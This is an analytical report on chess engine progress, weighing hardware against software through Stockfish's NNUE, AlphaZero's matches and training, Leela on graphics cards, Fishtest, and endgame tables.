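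By 2023, Stockfish used the hand-written function only for positions that one side had almost won on material, where speed mattered more than accuracy. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports the effect of deleting it, along with about a quarter of the engine's code. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the engine lost between 1.7 and 2.4 points. The developers thought this small loss would probably shrink in longer games.

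The trade-off between speed and accuracy then continued within the network code. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the hand-written function, added a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to judge. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) records that in February 2026 the developers removed a group of inputs to save 13 megabytes and a little work on each update, and the engine was no weaker. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) reports that in August they adopted a slightly slower network because its better evaluation outweighed the lost speed in very long games. The new network was slower because fewer of its intermediate numbers were zero, and the engine can skip zeros. Two networks with identical layers can therefore run at different speeds on the same processor.

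A change in November 2025 shows how much the processor can still matter. The developers added inputs for threats, each representing one piece attacking the square of another. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) gives the results of the usual tests on volunteers' machines. The wins and losses work out to a gain of about 2 points in ten-second games, 4 in one-minute games and 7 in much longer ones. On ARM processors, the type found in most phones, the developers measured a gain of 13.9 points in one-minute games, with a margin of about 2.

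If the other conditions were the same, the new network gained more than three times as much on ARM as on the project's usual mix of machines. The width of a processor's vector instructions and the speed of its memory both affect how fast a network runs, and either could explain the difference. The gain also appears to grow with thinking time, but this is less certain. Each of the three figures has a margin of error of 1 to 3 points, and the project stops a test as soon as the result looks good enough, which tends to exaggerate gains in short tests.

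Some improvements have been measured on only one kind of processor. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251201-1626* (2025) records that in December 2025 the project accepted faster code for updating the threat inputs, after 30,240 games on processors with one version of AVX-512. The gain was about 3 points on those processors, but it may have been larger, smaller or zero on others.

A cross-run test assumes that a tester can move one program from an old machine to a new one, and this has made the results harder to interpret than they used to be. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, comes as a single file that detects the processor's features and runs the code written for them, so the same file runs different instructions on each machine. Counting the extra speed as a hardware gain is a reasonable convention, but the gain also depends on a programmer having written the AVX-512 code.

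### Using Stockfish to rate processors

So far, the program's gain has depended on the machine. The dependence also runs in the other direction, since a processor's speed depends on the program that measures it. SPEC, an industry body whose benchmarks manufacturers use to compare processors, included Stockfish 15 in its 2026 suite. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r* describes the workload, which consists of three runs on a single thread, each to a depth of 26 plies:

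- positions 1 to 6 with the hand-written evaluation function
- positions 1 to 6 with NNUE
- positions 7 to 11 with NNUE

SPEC gave NNUE more positions because NNUE ran faster than the hand-written evaluation function when the organisation developed the benchmark. This can be consistent with the speeds from 2020 because the runs end at a fixed depth, not after a fixed number of nodes. The two functions lead the search through different trees, so NNUE can finish first if its tree is small enough, even if each node takes longer. In Stockfish 15, the NNUE setting also still used the hand-written function when one side was far ahead.

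To make the program portable, SPEC disabled, removed or rewrote the code that Stockfish's developers had written for particular processors and compilers. This is sensible for a benchmark, because the result would otherwise depend on which manufacturers' chips the developers had tuned for. But the benchmark therefore does not measure how fast a processor runs the version of Stockfish that people use. The result also depends more on the compiler, since a good one may restore some of the removed vector instructions.

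The measured speedup also depends on the mix of runs. Suppose a new processor is twice as fast as an old one with the hand-written function and three times as fast with NNUE. If each run took 100 seconds on the old processor, one run with the hand-written function and two with NNUE would take 50, 33 and 33 seconds on the new one, for an overall speedup of 2.6 times. With one run of each kind, the speedup would be 2.4 times.

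SPEC reports the time for each run in its logs, so a tester can separate the two evaluation functions. Stockfish's own speedtest command is a better guide for someone who wants to run the current engine, because it uses the code written for their processor. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how much faster that processor would run Rebel or an early version of Crafty. In the 2020 benchmark, a tester would have found that the instructions from AVX2 up to VNNI made Intel's chip about 1 percent faster with the older evaluation function and 7 percent faster with the network.

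## Matches between engines that run on different kinds of chip

Choosing the best instruction set made NNUE up to 28 percent faster on one Intel processor. An accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic of large neural networks quickly, can run a bigger network dozens of times faster, but only for engines built to use it. AlphaZero, an engine DeepMind introduced in 2017, relies on accelerators for nearly all its speed.

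### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero's network does two jobs. Given a position, it produces a probability for each legal move, which indicates how promising the move is, and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the engine uses these numbers in a method called Monte Carlo tree search:

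1. From the current position, the engine follows the highest-scoring move at each node until it reaches a position that is not yet in its tree.
2. The network evaluates this position, and the engine adds it to the tree.
3. The engine goes back up the line it followed. It adds 1 to the visit count of each move on the way and includes the new value in that move's average.
4. When its time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

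A move's score in step 1 is

average value + *c* × probability × √(visits to all moves at the node) / (1 + visits to this move)

where *c* is a constant that sets how widely the engine explores. Suppose *c* is 1.5 and the engine has made 100 visits at a node. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 90 visits and an average value of 0.20, so it scores 0.30. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average of 0.05, and scores 0.35. The engine tries B next, although A looks better so far. A third move with a probability of 0.001 and no visits scores only 0.015, counting its missing average as 0, so the engine leaves it alone. This is selective search of an extreme kind, and it keeps the tree small.

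In an alpha-beta engine, minimax can pass a single bad score up to the current position. AlphaZero instead averages the evaluations of many positions, and Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors then tend to cancel out.

### Why the search needs an accelerator

Accelerators are most efficient when they evaluate many positions together, because they can load the network's weights once for the whole batch. Alpha-beta search cannot make much use of this because it needs its scores one at a time. *AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, explains how Monte Carlo tree search fills a batch. After picking a position, the engine temporarily counts the visit as a loss. This makes the moves leading there look worse, so the next pass down the tree tends to end somewhere else. After eight passes, the engine sends eight positions to the chip and starts gathering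 the next eight while the chip is working.

Faster chips need very large batches, but these waste some computation because the engine picks the later positions in a batch before it has evaluated the earlier ones. Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, used batches of up to 896 positions on four graphics cards in 2021.

AlphaZero's network runs extremely slowly without an accelerator. A participant in the forum thread *AlphaZero beats AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish, and Elmo* estimated that matching its 80,000 positions per second would take about 2,000 Intel server processor cores. That is about 40 positions per second per core, while Stockfish searched about a million.

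### The two matches with Stockfish

DeepMind reported two matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, one in the 2017 preprint and a longer one a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues). AlphaZero ran on TPUs, accelerators that Google designed for its own data centres.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
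| AlphaZero's chips | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's chips | 64 processor threads | 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero and Stockfish | 80,000 and 70 million | 60,000 and 60 million |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
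| AlphaZero's lead in Elo | 100 (± 33) | 52 (± 8) |

In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers published complaints about the first match from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Stockfish normally spends extra time at critical moments, which the fixed minute per move prevented. The version used was a year old, and hardly anyone had tested it with so many threads. The hash table was also far too small for that many threads. At 70 million positions per second, Stockfish visited 4.2 billion positions in a minute, so a 1-gigabyte table had about one byte for every four positions.

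The second match fixed most of these problems. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish ran with the settings it had used in the 2016 final of TCEC, the online engine championship, including endgame tables for up to six pieces. Romstad had predicted many more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72 to 84 percent. AlphaZero's lead fell by about half, but longer thinking time also produces more draws, so the better settings may account for only part of the change. ChessBase reported the second lead as 104 rating points, twice the 52 that the rating formula gives for AlphaZero's score of 57.45 percent.

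DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against a January 2018 development version of Stockfish. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports almost the same result as against Stockfish 8. With a strong opening book, Stockfish won considerably more games but still lost the match. Some of those extra wins may have come from the random variation that DeepMind added to AlphaZero's opening moves to avoid repeated games.

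The most useful matches for comparing hardware are those in which AlphaZero had less time than Stockfish. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, when it was searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Pete reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero. AlphaZero therefore lost less than its 52-point lead when its time was cut by a factor of 10, or 3.3 halvings, and more than that lead when it was cut by a factor of 30, or 4.9 halvings. On average, it lost less than 16 points per halving over the first range and more than 10 over the second. Stockfish 8 lost a similar amount, 14 points, when hippke first halved its nodes.

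According to the preprint, AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, which would mean that the benefit of more computing power depends on the program. The evidence is weak because Stockfish had the 1-gigabyte hash table, and a small table hurts its play more in longer searches.

The matches with reduced time also suggest that AlphaZero would probably have lost to Stockfish without its TPUs, reversing their ranking. If four TPUs equal 2,000 processor cores, AlphaZero's network would have run on Stockfish's 44 cores at about one forty-fifth of its usual speed, and Stockfish was already ahead when AlphaZero had one thirtieth of the time. But the 2,000-core figure is one forum participant's estimate, and DeepMind could have trained a smaller network for ordinary processors.

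### Leela with and without a graphics card

Leela has played on both kinds of chip. In TCEC Season 12, in spring 2018, it ran only on an ordinary processor. Leela Chess Zero's own record lists 1 win (by forfeit), 2 draws and 25 losses. Haworth and Hernandez, in *TCEC Season 12*, expected a graphics card to help it greatly. That August, Leela returned to the same division with two graphics cards and finished first. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins the gold medal in TCEC Div 4* reports 14 wins, 12 draws and 2 losses. Rodent, which had come third in Season 12, finished 7.5 points behind Leela.

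Leela's network, the version of its program and its opponents all changed along with the graphics cards, so the cards alone may not explain the apparent reversal in rank.

*NNUE CS III*, a tournament report, better isolates the effect of the graphics card. It rates Leela more than 300 Elo points higher on a GTX 1050 Ti, a cheap graphics card, than on a CPU. Conventional engines gain nothing from the card, so any that are less than 300 points below Leela when it uses the card would be above it when it runs on a CPU.

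Stockfish 10 on a single core seems to have been such an engine. mattblachess, in *Lc0*, a spreadsheet of test matches, records that Leela beat it with 21 wins, 29 draws and no losses, a lead of about 156 points. If losing the card costs Leela 300 points, the four combinations look like this, with Stockfish 10 set at 0:

| | Without graphics card | With graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 10 | 0 | 0 |
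| Leela | −144 | +156 |

Suppose someone starts with Stockfish and no graphics card and ends with Leela and a card. If they buy the card first, it adds nothing, and the whole 156-point gain is attributed to software. If they install Leela first, they lose 144 points, and the card then adds 300, which is 192 percent of the total gain. These figures combine two testers' results with different networks and probably different cards, but the reversal in software's effect is fairly safe. It would disappear only if removing the card lowered Leela's rating by about half as much.

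A graphics card does not guarantee that Leela will be stronger than an engine running on an ordinary processor. Ivec (2019), in *Leela has no chance on anything below RTX cards series*, put a GTX 1060 into a computer from 2008 with a four-core processor. A close relative of Stockfish on the old processor was 80 to 100 points stronger than Leela on the much newer card. The RTX cards in the title were Nvidia's next generation, with special circuits for the low-precision matrix arithmetic that Leela uses.

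The opponent's software matters as much. A participant in *Stockfish 12 dominating CCRL* reported that CCRL's list for fast games put Stockfish 12 on one thread 50 points above Leela on an RTX 2080. Another participant guessed that Leela would still win a direct match. In mattblachess's longer games, a later Leela network beat Stockfish 12 on one core by 55.5 to 44.5.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke estimated that Leela would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 would need only about half as much computing to match it. At that level, doubling the computing added nearly 90 points to Stockfish 8's rating. In a comment on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he added that the neural network engine scaled slightly better than conventional engines with more computing and worse with less.

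The direction is believable, but the factor of two seems too favorable to Leela unless its network was very small. A modern core would evaluate about 40 positions per second with AlphaZero's network. A Pentium 200 is roughly 50 to 100 times slower even on code that does not use vector instructions, so it would evaluate perhaps a hundred positions in three minutes, and far fewer because it lacks those instructions. hippke gives no network size, though he notes that some old machines could not run a large network.

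### Exchange rates between chips

We can call a match between engines on different kinds of chip fair only if we know how much computing on one chip is equivalent to a given amount on the other. The second AlphaZero match is a good test case because the results with reduced time show roughly how large a hardware advantage AlphaZero could have given up.

Romstad also complained that Google did not sell its TPUs. Silver and colleagues answer that a TPU is roughly as fast as an Nvidia Titan V, a graphics card that cost about $3,000. Intel's list price for a 22-core processor like Stockfish's was about $4,100, so Stockfish's two processors cost about $8,200. AlphaZero's machine, with the same number of cores and four Titan Vs in place of its TPUs, would have cost about $20,200, or 2.5 times as much. A buyer who already owned the processors would pay only for the cards, about $12,000.

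AlphaZero's hardware was rated at about twice the power of Stockfish's, 590 watts against 290. Intel rated each processor at 145 watts, and Google rated each TPU at 75. With Titan Vs in place of the TPUs, at 250 watts each, the ratio would be 4.4.

AlphaZero's four TPUs can do at most 368 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Stockfish 8's 44 processor cores can do about 6 trillion if each core starts one vector instruction per cycle that multiplies 32 pairs of such numbers and adds the products. On that assumption, AlphaZero's machine could do about 60 times as many of these operations per second, although Stockfish 8 had no neural network and little use for this kind of arithmetic.

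**Positions searched.** By this measure, Stockfish had the advantage, by a thousand to one. Leela's supporters use an adjusted version called the Leela ratio, which takes AlphaZero's match as its standard, according to *How do you know if your cpu is equal to your gpu?* With the speeds from the preprint, it is

Leela ratio = 875 × Leela's positions per second / Stockfish's positions per second

The table shows who would probably have won if DeepMind had cut AlphaZero's thinking time to cancel out its hardware advantage under each rate.

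| Exchange rate | AlphaZero's computing relative to Stockfish's | Likely winner after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Positions searched | 0.001 | AlphaZero |
| Leela ratio | about 1, by definition | AlphaZero |
| Power | 2 to 4.4 | AlphaZero |
| Price | 2.5 | AlphaZero |
| Speed at running AlphaZero's network | 45 | Stockfish |
| 8-bit operations per second | 60 | Stockfish |

The winner changes somewhere between a factor of 10 and a factor of 30. The factors for price and power are well below that range, and those for the two measures of arithmetic speed are above it. Price and power are the sensible measures for someone choosing what to buy or run, and AlphaZero wins on both. The arithmetic measures compare how well each program uses a given number of multiplications. They also penalize AlphaZero for its large network, which its designers chose because they had chips that could run it.

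The Leela ratio is convenient, but like any measure based on nodes per second, it depends on the programs as well as the chips. Stockfish's switch to NNUE would have nearly doubled the ratio on the same two machines. Making Leela's network larger lowers the ratio because Leela then searches fewer positions. To keep the ratio fixed, a tester has to take processor cores away from Stockfish. mattblachess did something like this after a match against Stockfish 14 on two cores. He noted that Stockfish was still searching too many nodes and cut it to one core.

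Counting cores is an even worse way to compare the two kinds of chip. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026), a participant pointed out that eight RTX 5090 cards have 174,080 cores and suggested dividing that by the processor side's 512, which gives 340. But a graphics card core handles one number at a time, whereas a processor core with 512-bit vector instructions handles sixteen 32-bit numbers. Adjusting for this alone reduces the ratio to 21.

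Rating lists have no good solution either. Some adjust thinking times so that every engine gets the equivalent of a fixed time on one old processor. A participant in *Lc0 and future of rating lists* objected that comparing a two-core Athlon with a modern graphics card was not really fair, and said there was no simple way to adjust for a fast card.

### Tournament hardware

TCEC gives conventional engines a large processor server and Leela a machine with graphics cards, without using an exchange rate between the two. In 2018, some viewers called the cards a special privilege. Albert Silver, who had entered another neural network in the event, replied that the networks received two graphics cards instead of the 43-core machine.

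Leela has played Stockfish in most of the 100-game finals since 2020. The scores up to Season 26 come from Leela's own record, and the last two come from *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026).

| Season | Leela's accelerators | Leela's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 52.5 |
| 18 to 21 | 4 V100 | 46.5, 45.5, 47, 44 |
| 23 to 26 | 2 A100 | 41.5, 48, 48, 43 |
| 27 | not stated | 41.5 |
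| 28 | larger new machine | 42.5 |

Each match has a margin of error of about 35 to 50 Elo points, so most of the differences between seasons could be chance. The programs, the openings and sometimes the chips also changed between seasons. The table shows that Stockfish has usually been somewhat stronger under TCEC's rules, but it cannot show how much the accelerators contributed.

A software change on one side can decide such a match even when the hardware stays the same. In mattblachess's tests, Leela scored 53.5 out of 100 against Stockfish 11 on four cores. In the next match, a newer Leela network scored 44.5 against Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, also on four cores. Leela's result fell by about 60 Elo, with a margin of error of roughly 35.

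Chessdom described the new machine for Season 28, in 2025, as far beyond any other setup available to the public. Forum participants say that Leela now has eight RTX 5090s. Leela's score barely changed, as one would expect if extra computing helps neither side much at these speeds. In a later thread, Uski estimated the difference between 128 and 256 processor cores at 1 or 2 points. Leela also may not be able to use all of its cards fully. According to *Leela Hardware Question*, the processor becomes the bottleneck with eight cards, because it has to choose positions fast enough to keep them busy.

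After Stockfish had won six finals in a row against Leela, a participant in a thread about Stockfish 18 asked which engine had the better hardware, and another mocked the idea that hardware explained the losses. The results alone cannot show which engine had the better hardware. Leela averaged 44 percent in those finals, a deficit of about 41 Elo points. AlphaZero's results suggest that a tenfold change in computing is worth up to about 50 points in long games. People who disagree by a factor of ten about how much computing on one kind of chip equals a given amount on the other could therefore reasonably disagree about which program is better.

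Leela missed the final of Season 29, which ended in April 2026. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that a newer engine, Reckless, took its place. Reckless lost to Stockfish by 59 to 41, slightly worse than any of Leela's six results. Leela had scored 50 percent against Stockfish in the preceding division, but Uri Blass gave that score no weight because it came from so few games.

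Chess.com's championship gives Leela less powerful hardware than TCEC does. Uski, in *Lzero is number 5. engine?*, reports that Leela was fifth at Chess.com, well behind PlentyChess, and that it runs about ten times faster at TCEC. Leela did even worse around the turn of 2026, when it stood tenth or eleventh in both events, but Andrew Grant explained in Uski's *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments* that Chess.com had used a faulty build of the engine and would replay its event. Fifth place is easier to attribute to hardware. Chessdom counted at least six engines with a realistic chance of reaching TCEC's next final. A tenfold loss of speed might lower Leela's rating by a few dozen points, which could move it down several places among rivals that close.

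## Computing spent before the game begins

Stockfish plays without a graphics card, but its recent networks learned from positions that Leela, an engine built for graphics cards, had evaluated. Some of the computing behind Stockfish's moves therefore took place on other machines, long before the game. Pre-game computing also includes building endgame tables and running the test games that developers use to choose between versions.

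A cross-run test controls only the computing done during the game. When hippke cut Stockfish 13 to 20,000 nodes per move, he removed nearly all of its speed, but the engine still used a neural network that nobody could have trained on a 1990s PC in a reasonable time.

### Training AlphaZero

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and a network with random weights. Training then repeated a cycle:

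1. The engine plays games against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, or passes down its search tree, and then picks a move with a probability proportional to the visits that move received.
2. The engine records each position, the share of visits each move received and the result of the game.
3. A training program adjusts the weights so that the network's predictions come closer to these records.
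4. The engine uses the new weights in its next games.

Step 3 reduces the following error, where the sum runs over the legal moves:

error = (result − value)² − Σ [share of visits × ln(probability)] + a penalty for large weights

If the search gave a move 70 percent of the visits but the network had given it a probability of only 10 percent, that move adds 1.6 to the error. If training raises the probability to 70 percent, the move adds 0.25. The network gradually learns to predict with one evaluation what a search of 800 simulations would find. Its weights in effect store the results of earlier searches, so the next search starts from better predictions.

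Silver and colleagues report that 5,000 first-generation TPUs played the games and 64 second-generation TPUs adjusted the weights. Training took nine hours and 44 million games, with 40 milliseconds for each move. If each move occupied one TPU, the chips played about 4 billion moves and, at 800 simulations per move, ran 3.2 trillion simulations. That assumption fits the match with Stockfish, where four TPUs searched 80,000 positions per second, or 800 per chip every 40 milliseconds. VentureBeat gives 16 second-generation TPUs instead of 64 for the version in the 2018 paper, which hardly changes the total number of TPUs.

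AlphaZero's training games took 45,000 TPU-hours. A single Titan V graphics card, which is about as fast as a TPU, would have needed about five years. In games at one second per move, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four of the nine hours of training. The total covers one successful run and excludes other experiments, such as DeepMind's test of a different way of representing moves, which led to almost the same final result.

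The computing used to train AlphaZero is hard to add to what it used during play, because one training run serves any number of games. At three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, AlphaZero could use about 13 TPU-hours on its four TPUs in a 60-move game. Training then accounts for over 99.9 percent of the combined computing if the engine plays one game, about 78 percent if it plays 1,000, and 0.3 percent if it plays a million. Anyone who wants to count training as part of the hardware has to choose how many games to divide it among.

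### Leela's games and Stockfish's networks

Leela follows AlphaZero's method, but volunteers supply the computing for its training games. According to a post on the Leela Chess Zero blog, its author first thought of using Leela's data to train an NNUE network as an April Fools' joke. Shortly before that, in early 2021, the Stockfish and Leela teams had announced that they would work together on open data.

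Stockfish's developers soon adopted the idea. For Stockfish 14, they combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. When they announced Stockfish 17, they called Leela's data essential for training. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, came with a training system that could use more than 100 billion positions of Leela's data. For Stockfish 19, in September 2026, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and took all the scores from a strong Leela network.

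When Stockfish 14 came out, a new program that ran on graphics cards could train a good network in a couple of hours, not counting the work of producing the positions and their scores. At AlphaZero's 40 milliseconds per move, playing through 100 billion positions would take one TPU about 127 years. If one TPU handled each move, AlphaZero's games averaged 92 moves, and at that length the positions would fill more than a billion games. These figures give only a rough idea of the scale, because Leela's networks, searches and graphics cards all differ from AlphaZero's, and developers can use a position more than once.

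TCEC finals compare what Stockfish and Leela can do with their hardware during play. But Stockfish has also learned from Leela's earlier computing, so its wins over Leela in those finals are partly a result of work done on accelerators.

### Fishtest

Stockfish's developers test their changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. In *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, Gary Linscott reported that up to six computers at once had played over 400,000 games since the project announced Fishtest. By November 2026, Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games and used over 20,900 years of processor time, or about 64 seconds per game. It had used an average of roughly 1,500 processor-years per year since it started in 2013.

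Fishtest may have used more computing than AlphaZero's training. The forum estimate equates AlphaZero's four TPUs with 2,000 processor cores. At that rate, AlphaZero's training games would have taken about 2,600 core-years, and Fishtest's total is eight times that. The conversion is rough, and Fishtest's total covers more than 13 years of development rather than one training run. Even so, an engine without a neural network can clearly depend on a great deal of computing done before the game.

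Training produces a network, whereas a Fishtest test produces only a decision to accept or reject a change. Programmers still have to think of most of the changes, but the computing lets them recognise small improvements. *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025) reports a 50,000-game test with a margin of error of about 1.5 Elo points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so a 500-game test would have a margin of about 15 points. That is enough to recognise an improvement of 30 points but not one of 2, and most of Stockfish's recent changes are worth only a few points each.

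Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in the 12 months after Fishtest began. *Estimating Idea Production* looks for a more general connection, using the number of tests completed per day as the research input. Its fitted model is approximately

growth rate of efficiency = constant × efficiency^(−0.48) × (tests per day)^0.39

At a given level of efficiency, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31 percent. Each doubling of efficiency slows progress by about 28 percent, because further improvements are harder to find. The effect of testing is statistically significant, but the paper warns that the causation could partly run the other way, since rapid progress may attract more volunteers.

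The number of tests grew by 23 percent a year, while Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year. The paper treats all of the efficiency gain as software progress, including the jump from NNUE in 2020. This fits its definition, which covers only the computing needed during play. The paper also describes computing for experiments as an input that researchers can easily miss. The number of tests reflects some of this computing, but not the length of the tests or the computing used to produce the networks' training data.

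### A year of Fishtest on a 1997 desktop

To calculate how long one desktop computer from 1997 would have needed for an average year of Fishtest's games, we need two speeds. *Useful data* assumes 1 million nodes per second for Fishtest's processors.

 The 1997 desktop is assumed to be a 200 MHz Pentium searching 20,000 nodes per second, which is hammerklavier's measurement on a 75 MHz Pentium scaled up by clock speed. Then

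time needed = 1,500 years × 1,000,000 / 20,000 = 75,000 years

If the volunteers' processors averaged 2 million nodes per second, the Pentium would have needed 150,000 years to do the same work. *Useful data* records 2.3 million for one core of a good desktop processor in 2020, so 2 million is probably a cautious estimate. Even one test of 50,000 games of average length would have taken the Pentium about five years.

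A programming team in 1997 could instead have played the same number of games with the same time on the clock, which 1,500 desktops could have finished in a year. But in Fishtest's shorter games, each engine would then have searched about 5,400 nodes per move instead of 270,000. The same Pentium could search 3.6 million nodes in a three-minute tournament move. The team would therefore have chosen changes that work in very shallow searches, and some of those would have been wrong for serious games.

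### Endgame tables

A program builds an endgame table by working backwards from the checkmates. It finds the positions from which one side can force a checkmate, and repeats this until it finds no more. The positions that remain are draws.

Because the program has to cover every position with a given number of pieces, adding a piece multiplies the work by up to 64, the number of squares, for each kind of piece. Storage also grows quickly. The six-piece tables take 149 gigabytes, according to Jouni (2020) in *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test*. For seven pieces, the files that record only wins, draws and losses take 8.5 terabytes, according to Uski in *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*.

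The tables add surprisingly little playing strength. All the results below come from ten-second games except the last, which comes from one-minute games.

| Engine | Tables | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 6 pieces | 15.8 (± 1.3) |
| Stockfish 11 | 6 pieces | 15.8 (± 1.5) |
| Stockfish 12 | 6 pieces | 7.2 (± 1.4) |
| Stockfish 13 | 6 pieces | 11.1 (± 1.4) |
| Stockfish 15 | 6 pieces | 2.7 (± 1.4) |
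| Stockfish 17.1 | 6 pieces | 1.3 (± 1.5) |
| Stockfish in 2025 | 7 pieces | 1.8 (± 1.5) |

The gain from the tables fell by about half when Stockfish adopted NNUE in version 12. The network, which like the tables was produced by computing before the game, probably evaluated endgames better than the hand-written function did and so left less for the tables to correct. A participant in the discussion of the Stockfish 17.1 test suggested that engines had become too strong for the tables to matter, but he also wondered whether the test's one-sided openings had affected the result.

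Before running his experiments, hippke said the influence of endgame tables and opening books was small enough to neglect. The measurements support him on endgame tables, which added only 16 points, compared with the 941 that separated Rebel 6 from Stockfish 13. The amount of computing that went into a stored result is evidently a poor guide to its value in play.

### Who should get the credit?

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano wanted such stored knowledge excluded or measured separately because including it could greatly overstate the return on human research. He was trying to learn how much faster software improves when people put more effort into it, and a gain from a larger training run does not measure that.

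His comparison of Stockfish 8 with Fritz excludes the computing used to train networks but not the computing used by Fishtest, which had been running for about three years when Stockfish 8 came out. The factor of 50 he reported for software therefore still includes some benefit from pre-game computing.

A commenter on the post argued that the experiment had to deal with neural networks explicitly, because new hardware, not new algorithms, had made them practical. The commenter's example was KataGo, a Go engine that reached a strong amateur rank on a Go server while running on one processor core and making a single pass through its search tree per move. Older engines could not reach that rank even on large clusters. Almost none of KataGo's strength in that setting comes from the computing used during the game. The commenter considered it implausible to train such large networks on ordinary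 processors, let alone on 20-year-old ones.

The history of chess programming partly supports this. Silver and colleagues mention NeuroChess, a 1995 program that evaluated positions with a neural network and won only 13 percent of its games against the engine GnuChess with 2-ply searches. The basic idea was therefore available two decades before AlphaZero, but the later algorithms were partly new. AlphaZero's training cycle differed from NeuroChess's, and Nasu had to design a network that an ordinary processor could update after each move. Better hardware made these methods practical, but researchers still had to develop them.

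Christiano replied that the objection would hold if progress in neural networks were unrelated to progress in other software, but that he had seen no evidence that the two were unrelated. Better network designs and training methods also come from research, so excluding every gain from neural networks would discard some of the progress he wanted to measure.

Other estimates count the finished network as software, because a user can copy the file to an old machine and run it there. The 77 percent software share from the match between Rebel and Stockfish 13 follows this convention. NNUE was about 90 points stronger than the hand-written function when Stockfish adopted it. Moving those 90 points into a separate category lowers software's share of the 1,215-point gain to 70 percent. The network's advantage was probably larger in Stockfish 13, which used a later version.

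Each convention answers a different question:

| Treatment of a trained network | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Count it as software | How well can today's best program play on an old machine? |
| Exclude it or report it separately | How much have programmers' ideas added, apart from larger training runs? |
| Count its training as hardware | How much progress depended on faster machines at any stage? |

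Stored results also differ in how well an old machine can use them. The settings that Fishtest selected would require no extra computation on a 1997 desktop. The same desktop could run a small NNUE network slowly, but it had far too little disk space for the six-piece endgame tables.

The choice matters even for Christiano's example of a chess project that receives software from twenty years in the future. If the project receives a finished engine, it also receives the results of the computing that went into it. If it receives only the ideas and the training program's source code, it has to train the network on the computers of its own time.
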